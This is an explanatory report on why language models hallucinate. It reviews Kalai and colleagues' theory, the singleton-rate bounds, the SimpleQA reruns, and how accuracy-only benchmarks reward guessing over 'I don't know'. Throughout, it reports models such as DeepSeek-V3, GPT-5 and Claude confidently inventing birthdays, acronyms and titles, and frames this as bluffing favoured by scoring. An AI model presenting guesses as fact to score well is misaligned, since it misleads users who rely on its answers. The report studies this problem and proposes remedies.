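# Hallucination as confident guessing: how accuracy-only grading rewards it, and whether it is misalignment or mistake

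## What counts as a hallucination, and how language models are trained and graded

A large language model is a program that has learned to produce text from enormous amounts of existing text. ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek all run on one. These models sometimes state falsehoods as fluently and confidently as they state facts, and researchers call these falsehoods hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) report asking DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai. They told it to reply with a day and month if it knew. In three attempts on 11 May 2025, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. At least two of these dates had to be false because they all differed, and in fact all three were, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn. The model could have declined to answer, because the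 prompt included the words "if you know".

Newer models did no better with an acronym. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) open *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* with the question of what PGGB stands for, which they put to three chatbots on 11 November 2025. GPT-5 answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which doesn't fit the letters, and added that it trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek replied "Of course!" and gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". A diagram in the article gives another possible meaning, the Production Guild of Great Britain. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, had given both a real company with the wrong initials, Pacific Gas and Electric, and a "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau" that does not exist, according to *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate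 Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT. A competent human assistant would have admitted not knowing or asked where the letters came from.

### Plausible, false and confident

In this report, a hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a language model states with confidence. Requiring plausibility excludes gibberish, which current models rarely produce. Confidence can refer to either the wording of an answer or something inside the model that produced it, and here it refers to the wording. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, count a response as confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty, reasoning that an unhedged error gives the reader no cue to check it. If the date is wrong, "I'm not sure, but maybe 3 July" is therefore an error but not a hallucination.

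Many researchers use the word more loosely. In an MIT lecture, Kalai defined a hallucination as false information that a model outputs. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in their titles from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the first authors. Of these, 23 agreed that hallucination should be distinguished from expressed uncertainty, and 4 said their own work had done so. Anyone comparing hallucination rates from different papers should therefore first check how each paper counted hedged answers, such as those beginning with "I think".

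In practice, most errors come without such a warning. According to *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of the wrong answers in its tests carried no hedge. Models hedged more often when wrong (24.7% of answers) than when right (11.1%), but a reader could not have relied on the difference, because 64.0% of the hedged answers were wrong and so were 40.2% of those without a hedge. The tests also included questions that, like the one about PGGB, lack the context needed to settle what they are about. Models attempted 471 answers to such questions and mentioned the missing context or stated which reading they had assumed in only 27. GPT-5's answer on PGGB is a borderline case, because it included a remark that the letters can mean different things depending on context, but no admission that the model had no idea.

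### Contradicting the prompt and contradicting the world

Hallucinations can be intrinsic or extrinsic. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts material the user supplied. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a news story about a company whose revenue of $2.1 billion fell short of analysts' expectations. A model summarizing the story writes that the company exceeded them. The reader can catch this error by comparing the summary with the story. An extrinsic hallucination contradicts the outside world or the training data, and the reader can't detect it from the prompt alone. An example is a model naming Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which Jon Fosse won. The errors about Kalai's birthday and PGGB are also extrinsic.

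Some intrinsic hallucinations are stranger than a bad summary. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", again adding "if you know". In ten trials, it answered 2 or 3. Meta's assistant and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly, with answers as high as 7. The correct answer is 1, as the spelling in the question shows.

The older literature defines hallucination slightly differently. Liu and colleagues recount that the term first described machine translations unrelated to the source sentence, and then summaries containing anything the source document did not support, whether or not it was true. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) still gives an example of this kind, in which an article reports that American regulators approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019 and the summary adds that China has begun testing a COVID-19 vaccine. The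 addition counts as extrinsic, even if it is true, because the article neither supports nor contradicts it. Once people began asking chatbots questions without a source document, the standard became facts about the world. The definition in this report follows the newer usage and requires that the statement be false.

### How developers train a model

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns from a vast collection of text to predict each next word from the words before it. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) After "the capital of France is", for example, it gives "Paris" a high probability and almost everything else a very low one. Developers get a crude first chatbot, called the base model, by running this predictor repeatedly and adding each new word to the text so far. No step in this process labels a sentence true or false. OpenAI's *Why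 language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that the model sees only examples of fluent language and has to infer from them what else people might write.

Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions and, ideally, stops making things up. Much of it uses reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer, a grader scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores come from people's judgements of which answers are better, usually through a second model trained to imitate those judgements. For other tasks, a program can do the grading, for example by checking a sum or running a piece of code. All major general-purpose models now use reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning, according to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our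 annual report can track*, and the gains have been largest on problems whose answers are easy to verify.

These methods have helped. Hallucinations have become less common, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The remaining question is why they persist after developers have worked for years to remove them.

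### How developers grade it

Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions, one of which asks in what years the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. SWE-bench has 2,294 programming problems taken from real software projects. Leaderboards rank models by their scores, and companies quote the scores when they release a model. Well before release, developers also use the scores to choose between training data, model designs and training methods.

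Most benchmarks use binary grading, which gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Abstentions, which are responses that give no answer, such as "I don't know" or a request for more context, also score 0. The headline figure is accuracy, the share of all questions the model got right, and it is the same whether the model made up answers to the remaining questions or abstained.

A few evaluators report accuracy and hallucination separately, and the two rankings can differ greatly. The testing firm Artificial Analysis does this in its benchmark of factual knowledge, AA-Omniscience. Its hallucination rate counts only the questions a model failed to answer correctly, and gives the share on which the model guessed instead of abstaining. In one 2026 ranking on Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%. The lowest hallucination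 rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model so small that it probably knew few of the answers. It must have abstained on nearly all the questions it would have got wrong. That is valuable in a source of information, but few people would choose an assistant for that alone.

Abstaining at the right moments depends on calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with an example from the statistician Philip Dawid, in which a weather forecaster gives a probability of rain each morning. At a minimum, the average forecast should match the share of days on which it rains. Dawid's stricter test applies to each forecast value separately, so it should rain on about 70% of the days when the forecaster said 70%. Likewise, a model should be right on about 70% of the answers in which it has 70% confidence.

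A model can be well calibrated without knowing much. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet. Calibration also doesn't determine what a model will do. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could get every answer wrong and still have no calibration error, provided it assigned 0% confidence to each one. But calibration can be easier to achieve than knowledge. In OpenAI's example, a small model that knows no Māori can simply say so when asked a question in that language, while a model that knows some Māori has to judge whether it knows enough to answer.

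### The argument and its history

Kalai and colleagues, whose argument this report examines, compare a language model to a student in an exam. A student who does not know an answer can leave a blank and get nothing, or guess and perhaps get a mark. In a written exam the guess may be a bluff, presented as if the student knew the answer. Bluffs tend to be specific, such as "September 30" where an honest student would have put "sometime in autumn". Language models are in a similar position because pretraining leaves gaps in their knowledge and binary grading gives an abstention the same zero as a wrong answer. A model that names a birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so over thousands of questions it will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits ignorance. Developers select and tune their models by such scores, so guessing survives the post-training that was supposed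 to remove it. Kalai and colleagues add that people learn the value of expressing uncertainty outside school, where a confident wrong answer has consequences, whereas models are always graded as if in an exam. They propose taking marks off for wrong answers and stating the penalty beforehand, as some exam boards have done to discourage guessing.

In 2024, Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, published a proof that models which are well calibrated after pretraining must hallucinate on certain kinds of fact. The proof did not cover prompts or the option of abstaining. Their longer argument, written with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, appeared as a preprint dated 4 September 2025, and OpenAI published a plain-language account the next day. Every author except Vempala was an OpenAI employee at some stage. *Nature* had received a manuscript on 1 July 2025. It accepted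 the paper on 15 April 2026 and published it online on 22 April and in print on 28 May, under the new title and with the DOI 10.1038/s41586-026-10549-w. The substantially revised version opens with the PGGB example instead of the birthday, no longer refers to an "epidemic" of penalising uncertainty, and adds an experiment on four leading models to test whether announcing the scoring rule changes which of two systems looks better.

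Accounts of the research differ on whether it shows that hallucination is unavoidable. In a November 2026 Georgia Tech article, *The Mathematics of AI Safety*, Vempala calls hallucinations "inevitable", while OpenAI lists their inevitability among the misconceptions that the research corrects, because a model can always abstain. The preprint limits the claim to base models, since a program that looked up answers to a fixed list of questions and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

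Comparing a model to a student who bluffs implies something about what the model knows. Kalai and colleagues describe students who bluff as submitting plausible answers "in which they have little confidence", which is a claim about the students' state of mind. The scoring arithmetic requires only a chance of being right and a rule for awarding points, so it would apply equally to a machine that picked its answers at random. A student who sincerely misremembers might also write "September 30" and earn the same zero, but most people would judge him quite differently from one who bluffs. A distinction that Google DeepMind draws between misalignment and honest mistake likewise depends on what an AI knows when it acts. DeepSeek-V3's three dates are compatible with either explanation, so they don't show whether the model knew it was bluffing.

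## Errors that training on text leaves behind, before any grading

Pretraining alone can produce false birthdays like the ones DeepSeek-V3 gave. Nobody has scored the model's answers at that stage, so it can't have learned that guessing raises its score. False statements in the training text cause some of the errors, but Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model will state falsehoods even if all of its training text is true.

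This needs proof, because some models never err. A program that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no false statements, and neither does one that recites random passages from an error-free library. But neither program does what pretraining is meant to do, which is match the probabilities of ordinary text, including text the model hasn't seen. A model that matched them perfectly wouldn't err either, but it would need an impossible amount of data. The result applies to the models in between, which fit a large but finite library well. It holds whether or not they write one word at a time.

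### Turning a writer into a classifier

Kalai and colleagues compare writing with an easier task, judging whether a given text is valid. They divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones, which includes abstentions, and a set E of errors. In their "Is it valid?" problem, a test-taker labels each text valid or invalid. A coin toss decides whether the text comes from the training distribution, in which case it is assumed to be valid, or is an error picked at random from E.

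A language model can take this test without further training because it already assigns every text a probability. The rule is to call a text valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and invalid otherwise. The share of items this rule mislabels, err_iiv, sets a floor under the share of errors in the model's own writing, err:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

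The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of erroneous ones, so it is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the cut-off and the share of real text that does.

The bound follows from the two ways the classifier can go wrong: accepting an error and rejecting valid text. Each error appears in the test with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model generates any error the classifier accepts with probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as often. For the second case, suppose that 30% of real text falls below the cut-off. If δ is 0, then 30% of the model's output must fall there too. Each text below the cut-off has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones together make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, which is very little. The rest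 of that 30% must be errors.

One version of the theorem includes questions, such as one asking for a birthday the model has never seen. If the training text always answers such questions with a date, the model can do no better than give each of the 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 wrong dates, so the cut-off is 1/364, and every date falls just below it. The classifier therefore rejects everything, which is right for the errors and wrong for the valid half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. The bound comes to 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, almost exactly how often a random date is wrong. By contrast, a good model easily tells "Greetings" from "Greatings", so for spelling err_iiv is close to 0 and the bound permits nearly perfect results.

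The bound is useful only if δ is small. A model that always abstains, for example, has a large δ because it puts all its probability on a reply that real text seldom gives, so the bound doesn't constrain it. But pretraining minimizes a loss, the average of −log p(x) over the training texts, where p(x) is the probability the model gives to text x. Suppose we multiply the probabilities of all texts above the cut-off by a factor s, then rescale everything to add up to 1. The slope of the loss at s = 1 has magnitude δ, so if δ is not 0, some small change in s would lower the loss. A large network can approximate such a simple change, so ordinary training should leave δ small.

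Measurements of base models also support this. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Nearly all the base models, including the small ones, were well calibrated when they answered directly, though post-training could undo this. The tests measured calibration over the meanings of answers, which is related to δ but not identical to it.

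### Facts that appear only once

The general bound doesn't specify how often the classifier fails, but for arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues can estimate the failure rate from the training data. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) distinguishes arbitrary facts, which a model has to learn from observation, from systematic facts, whose truth follows from underlying rules. For example, someone's birthday is an arbitrary fact, while the sum of two numbers is systematic.

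A model will get most arbitrary facts wrong if it never saw them, but it's hard to count the facts missing from its training data. Alan Turing found a way to estimate how much is missing from a sample. Suppose a naturalist catches 1,000 butterflies, and 200 of them belong to species caught only once. So many species caught only once suggest that many more remain uncaught. Turing's estimate of the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is 200/1,000, or 20%. Statisticians call this chance the missing mass.

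For a language model, the one-offs are questions that the training data answer exactly once, such as a birthday that appears in a single obituary. Kalai and colleagues call the number of such questions, divided by the number of training examples N, the singleton rate, or sr. If it is 20%, then the model has never seen an answer to about 20% of new questions from the same source. These unseen facts cause the errors. The singletons themselves only indicate how many unseen facts there are, and the model may remember them perfectly well. With at least 99% probability,

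err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the number of wrong answers to a single question (the smallest such number, if it varies).

In their summary, Kalai and colleagues say that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. The exact guarantee is lower because two more terms are subtracted. With 364 wrong dates and δ = 0, the second term subtracts about half a percentage point. The third subtracts 11.8 points for N = 1 million examples, which leaves about 8%, and 1.5 points for N = 100 million, which leaves about 18%. With 100,000 examples the bound is negative, so it guarantees nothing. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model could keep its error rate to about 20.1% when N is 100 million. For large data sets, then, the singleton rate is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve on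 arbitrary facts.

### Testing the relation

The companies that build the leading models rarely disclose their training data, so Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, made their own training data. They tested Kalai and Vempala's 2024 bound, under which the hallucination rate is at least roughly the singleton rate minus miscalibration. Their first models were very simple and predicted each item in a list from the one before it. Each model learned from 10,000 film records giving an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year, and then wrote 10,000 of its own. Miao and Kearns varied how often records repeated, which moved the singleton rate from 0 to 100%. The hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. A perfectly calibrated model's rate should have risen close to 100%, but these models became less calibrated as the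 singleton rate rose, which lowered the bound.

They then trained two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2, both older language models, on 10,000 invented biographies, and this time they also deliberately worsened the calibration. When they repeated 5% of the examples ten times late in training, the smaller T5 model hallucinated about 40% less, and its accuracy on direct questions held steady. This is good evidence that worse calibration reduces hallucination, because the singleton rate had not changed. But GPT-2 hallucinated only 8–10% less, and only when the repetition came early. Late repetition made it hallucinate more, which the theory doesn't explain.

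Miao and Kearns treat the bound as a guide because the strength of the relation varied between models. In *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues say that the study "largely corroborates" their account. The check was not entirely independent, since the study's published version names its reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", which match the initials and affiliations of Kalai and Vempala. *PhantomBench* (2026) calls it well established that models fabricate more about concepts that are rarer in their pretraining data. This gives the account broader support, but almost any theory of hallucination would predict the same pattern.

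The theory's assumptions are more open to challenge. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, examine those behind the 2024 version. One is that, given the training text, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. They show that under this assumption, any model that says new things will hallucinate, even if it isn't calibrated. If it spreads its probability over many new statements, most of them are false, and if it concentrates its probability on a few, it has no way of picking the true ones.

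That assumption is too pessimistic for real models, which can correctly add numbers they have never seen together. It suits birthdays but fails wherever there is a pattern to learn. The general bound of 2025 doesn't need it, but the singleton bound needs a similar one, that correct answers are random and independent across questions. Both bounds also assume that the training data look like ideal dialogues containing the kinds of questions users will ask. Kalai and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic but expect a mismatch to cause more errors. Das and Srivastava tried a less restrictive setting, with simple models trained on 2,350 customer reviews, and found that hallucination rose with the share of new statements. But they counted a text as a hallucination if it could not pass as a review, so the errors they measured were closer to gibberish than to false facts such as a wrong birthday.

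### Poor models and false training data

Some errors occur even though the training data contain plenty of information. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence with "He", it has to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" based only on the words "out of". If both sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it learns from.

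Counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" is hard for a related reason, which is that the model receives the word as chunks such as D/EEP/SEE/K, not letters. Kalai and colleagues report in a preprint that DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, spells the word letter by letter and correctly counts one D. They infer that DeepSeek-V3's trouble with the question came from a poor model rather than missing data.

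Publication titles fit the theory less well. Authors list their work on websites and CVs and other people cite it, so few titles should be singletons. Yet models often invent them. Asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation, GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama gave three different titles, dated 2002, 2005 and 2007, and every title and year was wrong. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. If so, a low singleton rate doesn't guarantee few hallucinations. The general bound covers errors from both singletons and unreliable storage, because it implies only that a model that can't tell valid titles from invalid ones will write invalid ones.

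Real training text also contains falsehoods, and base models repeat them. The theorems don't cover these errors because they assume error-free data. Repeated falsehoods are the easiest kind of error to explain, and post-training has reduced some of them, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue that no language model can avoid hallucination, whatever its design or training data. They use Cantor's diagonal argument. They list all models of a certain kind and all questions, then define the truth so that the correct answer to the first question differs from the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second question differs from the second model's, and so on. Every model is then wrong at least once, and a refinement makes each of them wrong infinitely often.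 In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) repeat the argument and add problems that no program can solve in every case, such as determining whether a given program will ever stop running.

We can learn little from these proofs about how often a chatbot will invent a birthday. The first uses a ground truth constructed so that the models get it wrong, and infinitely many errors can still be a tiny fraction of the answers people receive. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) takes this position. The proofs also make little allowance for models that decline to answer. Xu and colleagues count anything other than the single correct answer as a hallucination, while Mohsin and colleagues' theorem about stopping programs covers only models that answer yes or no. Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers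 never hallucinates, and they restrict their claim to "useful" models, which eventually answer some question from outside their training data.

Kalai and colleagues reply that a model can always abstain. This fits their theorem, because an error-free model only has to have a large δ, and post-training need not keep δ small. In a December 2025 talk on his work with Kalai and colleagues, Vempala said that post-training could in principle eliminate hallucination. He later described hallucinations as "inevitable", which is consistent with this if he meant base models.

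But a model that abstains also withholds answers it would have got right. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, proves that in some fields this loss is unavoidable. If a formal theory is rich enough for Gödel's incompleteness theorem to apply, no program that always replies can answer yes to every statement the theory proves and no to every statement it refutes. A program that never errs must therefore sometimes abstain on statements the theory settles. The obstacle disappears in simpler theories, such as arithmetic with addition only. Imamura's theorem concerns the worst case and, as he points out, doesn't estimate how often deployed models hallucinate.

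If unseen birthdays make up 20% of the questions, a model that abstains on all of them loses only its lucky guesses, about one correct answer in every 1,800 questions. Abstaining loses more correct answers when the model has partial knowledge and its guesses are often right. To abstain in either case, the model needs some way to tell which answers it doesn't know.

A model can make every error in this section without a policy of bluffing. A base model asked for an unfamiliar birthday gives a definite date because obituaries and biographies do. It sounds confident because the people who wrote them knew the date and stated it plainly. It can give a different date each time because it samples almost evenly from the whole year. DeepSeek-V3 had already gone through post-training, so its three dates may have had other causes as well, but a model that had never been graded could have produced them.

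## Why guessing beats "I don't know" under right-or-wrong scoring

Pretraining alone can make a model guess, and binary grading adds a second reason to guess, since a wrong answer scores no lower than an abstention. Kalai and colleagues show in a small theorem, Observation 1, that this second reason holds however unsure the test-taker is.

### Observation 1 and its proof

Suppose a question has a finite set of plausible responses, some of which are abstentions. A binary grader scores each response 0 or 1, giving every abstention 0 and at least one other response 1. The test-taker knows these rules but can only assign probabilities to which responses earn a 1. According to Observation 1, an abstention never has the highest expected score, whatever those probabilities are.

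A response's expected score is the probability that it scores 1, which is 0 for an abstention. Some response always scores 1, so the probabilities of all the responses add up to at least 1. At least one response must therefore have a positive probability, and giving it has a higher expected score than abstaining. For a birthday, the probabilities of the 365 dates add up to 1, so the most likely date has a probability of at least 1/365.

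The proof holds even if the test-taker's beliefs are badly calibrated or foolish. It also covers models that can search the web, because a model whose search fails must still choose between guessing and abstaining. But the question must have an answer that the grader accepts, since otherwise a guess and an abstention both score 0. The grader must also not count "I don't know" as correct, which some graders do. For example, the Bias Benchmark for QA describes a Christian and a Muslim running from a bombing and asks which of them probably planted the bomb, and the correct answer is that nobody can tell.

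Observation 1 concerns whether a model answers, not how confident it sounds. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA and published the instructions for its automatic grader. The grader accepts a correct answer even if the model adds that it isn't sure, and rejects a wrong one even if the model hedges. "3 July, but I'm guessing" therefore scores the same as "3 July". This kind of scoring gives a model a reason to guess, but neither encourages nor discourages presenting the guess as certain. It does favour precise answers over vague ones. If a paper has 120,000 citations, the grader treats "around 100k" as no attempt.

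### The penalty that makes abstaining worthwhile

Suppose a wrong answer now costs L points, while a correct one still earns 1 and an abstention 0. A test-taker whose answer has probability p of being right can expect to score

p − (1 − p)L

which is above 0 only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). This is the confidence threshold, t. Solving for the penalty gives

L = t/(1 − t)

A penalty of 1 sets the threshold for answering at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75% and a penalty of 9 at 90%. (The preprint gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but this is a misprint, since a penalty of 2 sets the threshold at two-thirds.) If a model is 60% likely to be right, answering scores an average of 0.2 points with a penalty of 1, −0.6 with a penalty of 3 and −3 with a penalty of 9. It should answer in the first case and abstain in the others. Binary grading has a penalty of 0, so the threshold is also 0 and any chance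 of being right is enough to justify answering.

An examiner can avoid negative marks and get the same effect by giving t points for an abstention, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t turns them into 0, 1 and −L, so the best choice is always the same under both schemes. Kalai and colleagues prefer rewarding abstentions because it is easier to follow. If an abstention earns 75% of the credit, a test-taker should answer only when more than 75% likely to be right.

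A small penalty for wrong answers is enough to deter blind guessing. It must exceed 1/364 of a point for birthdays and a third of a point for multiple-choice questions with four options. Educated guesses are harder to deter. If the penalty is a third of a point, a model that has narrowed four options down to two still gains a third of a point on average by picking one of them.

### Two models on SimpleQA

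Kalai and colleagues illustrated the problem in September 2025 with two small OpenAI models, o4-mini and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini (called GPT-5-mini in the *Nature* article). For the *Nature* article, they ran both models again, first with the plain questions and then with an instruction to make a best guess if unsure. The last column below is right answers minus wrong answers, which is the score per 100 questions at L = 1.

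| Model and test | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, 2025 figures | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini, 2025 figures | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |
| o4-mini, rerun | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, rerun | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | −59.1 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | −54.9 |

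In the 2025 figures, o4-mini beat gpt-5-thinking-mini by two points on accuracy but gave almost three times as many wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses L points, o4-mini scores 24 − 75L per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26L. The scores are equal when L is 2/49, or about 0.04. So anyone who thinks a wrong answer does at least a twentieth as much harm as a right answer does good should prefer gpt-5-thinking-mini.

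o4-mini's lead probably came from guessing. These figures alone could also be explained by o4-mini having more knowledge, but when both models had instructions to guess in the rerun, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate of the two. The instruction hardly changed o4-mini's results, since it had already been answering nearly everything.

GPT-5-mini's two results are the better demonstration because they compare one model under two policies. When told to guess, it answered about 62 more questions in every 100, which raised its right answers by 5.8 points and its wrong answers by 55.9. Under binary grading, its earlier caution had therefore lowered its accuracy by 5.8 points, more than a quarter of what it could have scored. Caution would have scored higher if the penalty for each wrong answer had been more than about a tenth of the credit for a right one.

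### How the leading benchmarks treat abstentions

SimpleQA at least records abstentions separately. Kalai and colleagues examined how ten other influential benchmarks, taken from four leaderboards, treat them. Nine use binary grading and give no credit for an abstention: GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval, Omni-MATH, BBH, the hardest part of MATH, MuSR, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. A reply that doesn't help solve the problem gets 3 or 4, while a "fair" reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so "I don't know" may score lower than a reply with hallucinations.

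The sample of ten benchmarks is small, and Kalai and colleagues chose it for influence, not to represent the whole field. They note that one of the leaderboards, HELM, belongs to a collection of hundreds of evaluations, some of which accept "I don't know". The ten also vary in their relevance to hallucination. IFEval, for example, asks for a summary of at least 300 words without commas, and a model that fails at this has not stated a falsehood. On the other hand, several of the benchmarks use language models as graders, which sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct. Bluffing therefore raises scores a little more than it would under the formal rules alone.

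The survey dates from June 2025, and some scoring has changed since. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of the firm's Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine evaluations used to rank models. One evaluation, AA-Omniscience, now counts errors against a model. Accuracy on it makes up 10% of the index, and a low hallucination rate can add up to another 5%.

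That 5% is a stiffer penalty than it looks. Suppose a model gets half the AA-Omniscience questions right and a quarter wrong, and abstains on the rest. Replacing one abstention with a wrong answer would lower its score about twice as much as a right answer would raise it, so the model should abstain unless it is about two-thirds likely to be right. This threshold varies from model to model because the formula uses rates.

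The rest of the index has changed little. Six evaluations, which make up 65% of it, give zero for a failed attempt and would also give zero to a model that declined the task. They include tests of programming and scientific work, and a revised set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Another, AutomationBench-AA, gives zero to an AI agent that breaks a rule while working in simulated office software, however much of the task it completed. This discourages reckless steps by an agent that has already earned some credit, but an agent that has achieved nothing can still try anything without lowering its score.

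Outside the index, Artificial Analysis runs a test of legal work, Harvey LAB-AA, which gives no credit for a document containing a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. A model gains nothing by declining the whole task, but leaving out an uncertain citation can keep it from losing all credit. Individual developers have also begun to count errors. Kalai and colleagues mention that Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score", which subtracts wrong answers from right ones.

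Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, but it drops to third, behind Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5, when each wrong answer subtracts a point.

### Penalties before language models

Kalai and colleagues trace error penalties to a 1970 paper by the engineer C. K. Chow on machines that recognize patterns, such as printed characters. Chow's machine can reject a character instead of naming it, perhaps so that a person can look at it. The best rule is to reject a character whenever its most likely reading has too low a probability, and the cut-off depends on how much worse an error is than a rejection. This is the threshold rule above, with a rejection in place of "I don't know".

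Examiners have long applied the same idea to people. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues list India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams, the Mathematical Association of America's competitions, and earlier versions of the American SAT, AP and GRE. All have either taken marks off for wrong answers or given some credit for blanks. The instructions explain the scoring, so candidates can work out when a guess is worth making.

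Wei and colleagues had already suggested an adjustable penalty for SimpleQA in 2024. They noted that with a penalty of 9 points per wrong answer, a model could score above zero only if it was right on at least 90% of the questions it attempted, and none of the eight models they tested came close. They mainly reported a different measure, the F-score, which combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over attempted ones. Kalai pointed out to them that this measure has a loophole, since a model always gains by answering when it is more than 50% likely to be right. Their formula implies an even lower threshold, half the model's own F-score. GPT-4o had an F-score of 38.4%, so it stood to gain from any answer with more than about a 19% chance of being right.

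The people who build benchmarks thus knew about penalties. Kalai and colleagues add a proposal that the main benchmarks use penalties and state them in each question.

### Objections

One could defend binary grading as a way to measure what a model knows, separately from how it behaves when it doesn't know. A developer checking whether new training data has taught a model more chemistry doesn't need to penalize wrong answers. But accuracy only measures knowledge fairly if all the models guess. GPT-5-mini's accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 16.0% to 21.8% without the model learning anything. The remedy is to tell every model to guess, as Kalai and colleagues recommend when there is no penalty for wrong answers.

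Evaluators could report hallucinations separately from accuracy. Kalai and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because developers and customers focus on a few headline figures. They cite Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which found that hallucination benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction within the AI community". For example, companies often quote only a model's accuracy on SimpleQA, even though Wei and colleagues, who created it, described the ideal model as one that answers as many questions correctly as possible without attempting those it isn't confident about. This objection depends on how people use scores, not on mathematics, so it would no longer apply if buyers began to compare hallucination rates as closely as accuracy.

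Another objection is that users often want a best guess. Someone trying to remember the name of a film would rather get a likely title than "I don't know", and a programmer with good tests can try a doubtful fix and discard it if it fails. In such cases the right penalty for a wrong answer is close to zero. Kalai and colleagues accept that how serious an error is depends on the situation, and they see this as a reason to vary the penalty. They contrast a made-up acronym with a false claim about how many people a lift can carry.

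However, the film-lover would benefit most from a guess that the model labels as a guess, which a simple penalty for wrong answers doesn't encourage. SimpleQA's grader marks a wrong answer as wrong however carefully the model hedges it, so when the penalty is high, it is safest to withhold even a useful hunch. Kalai and colleagues call their three categories of correct, incorrect and abstaining "deliberately simple", and would like future tests to give credit for phrases such as "I would guess".

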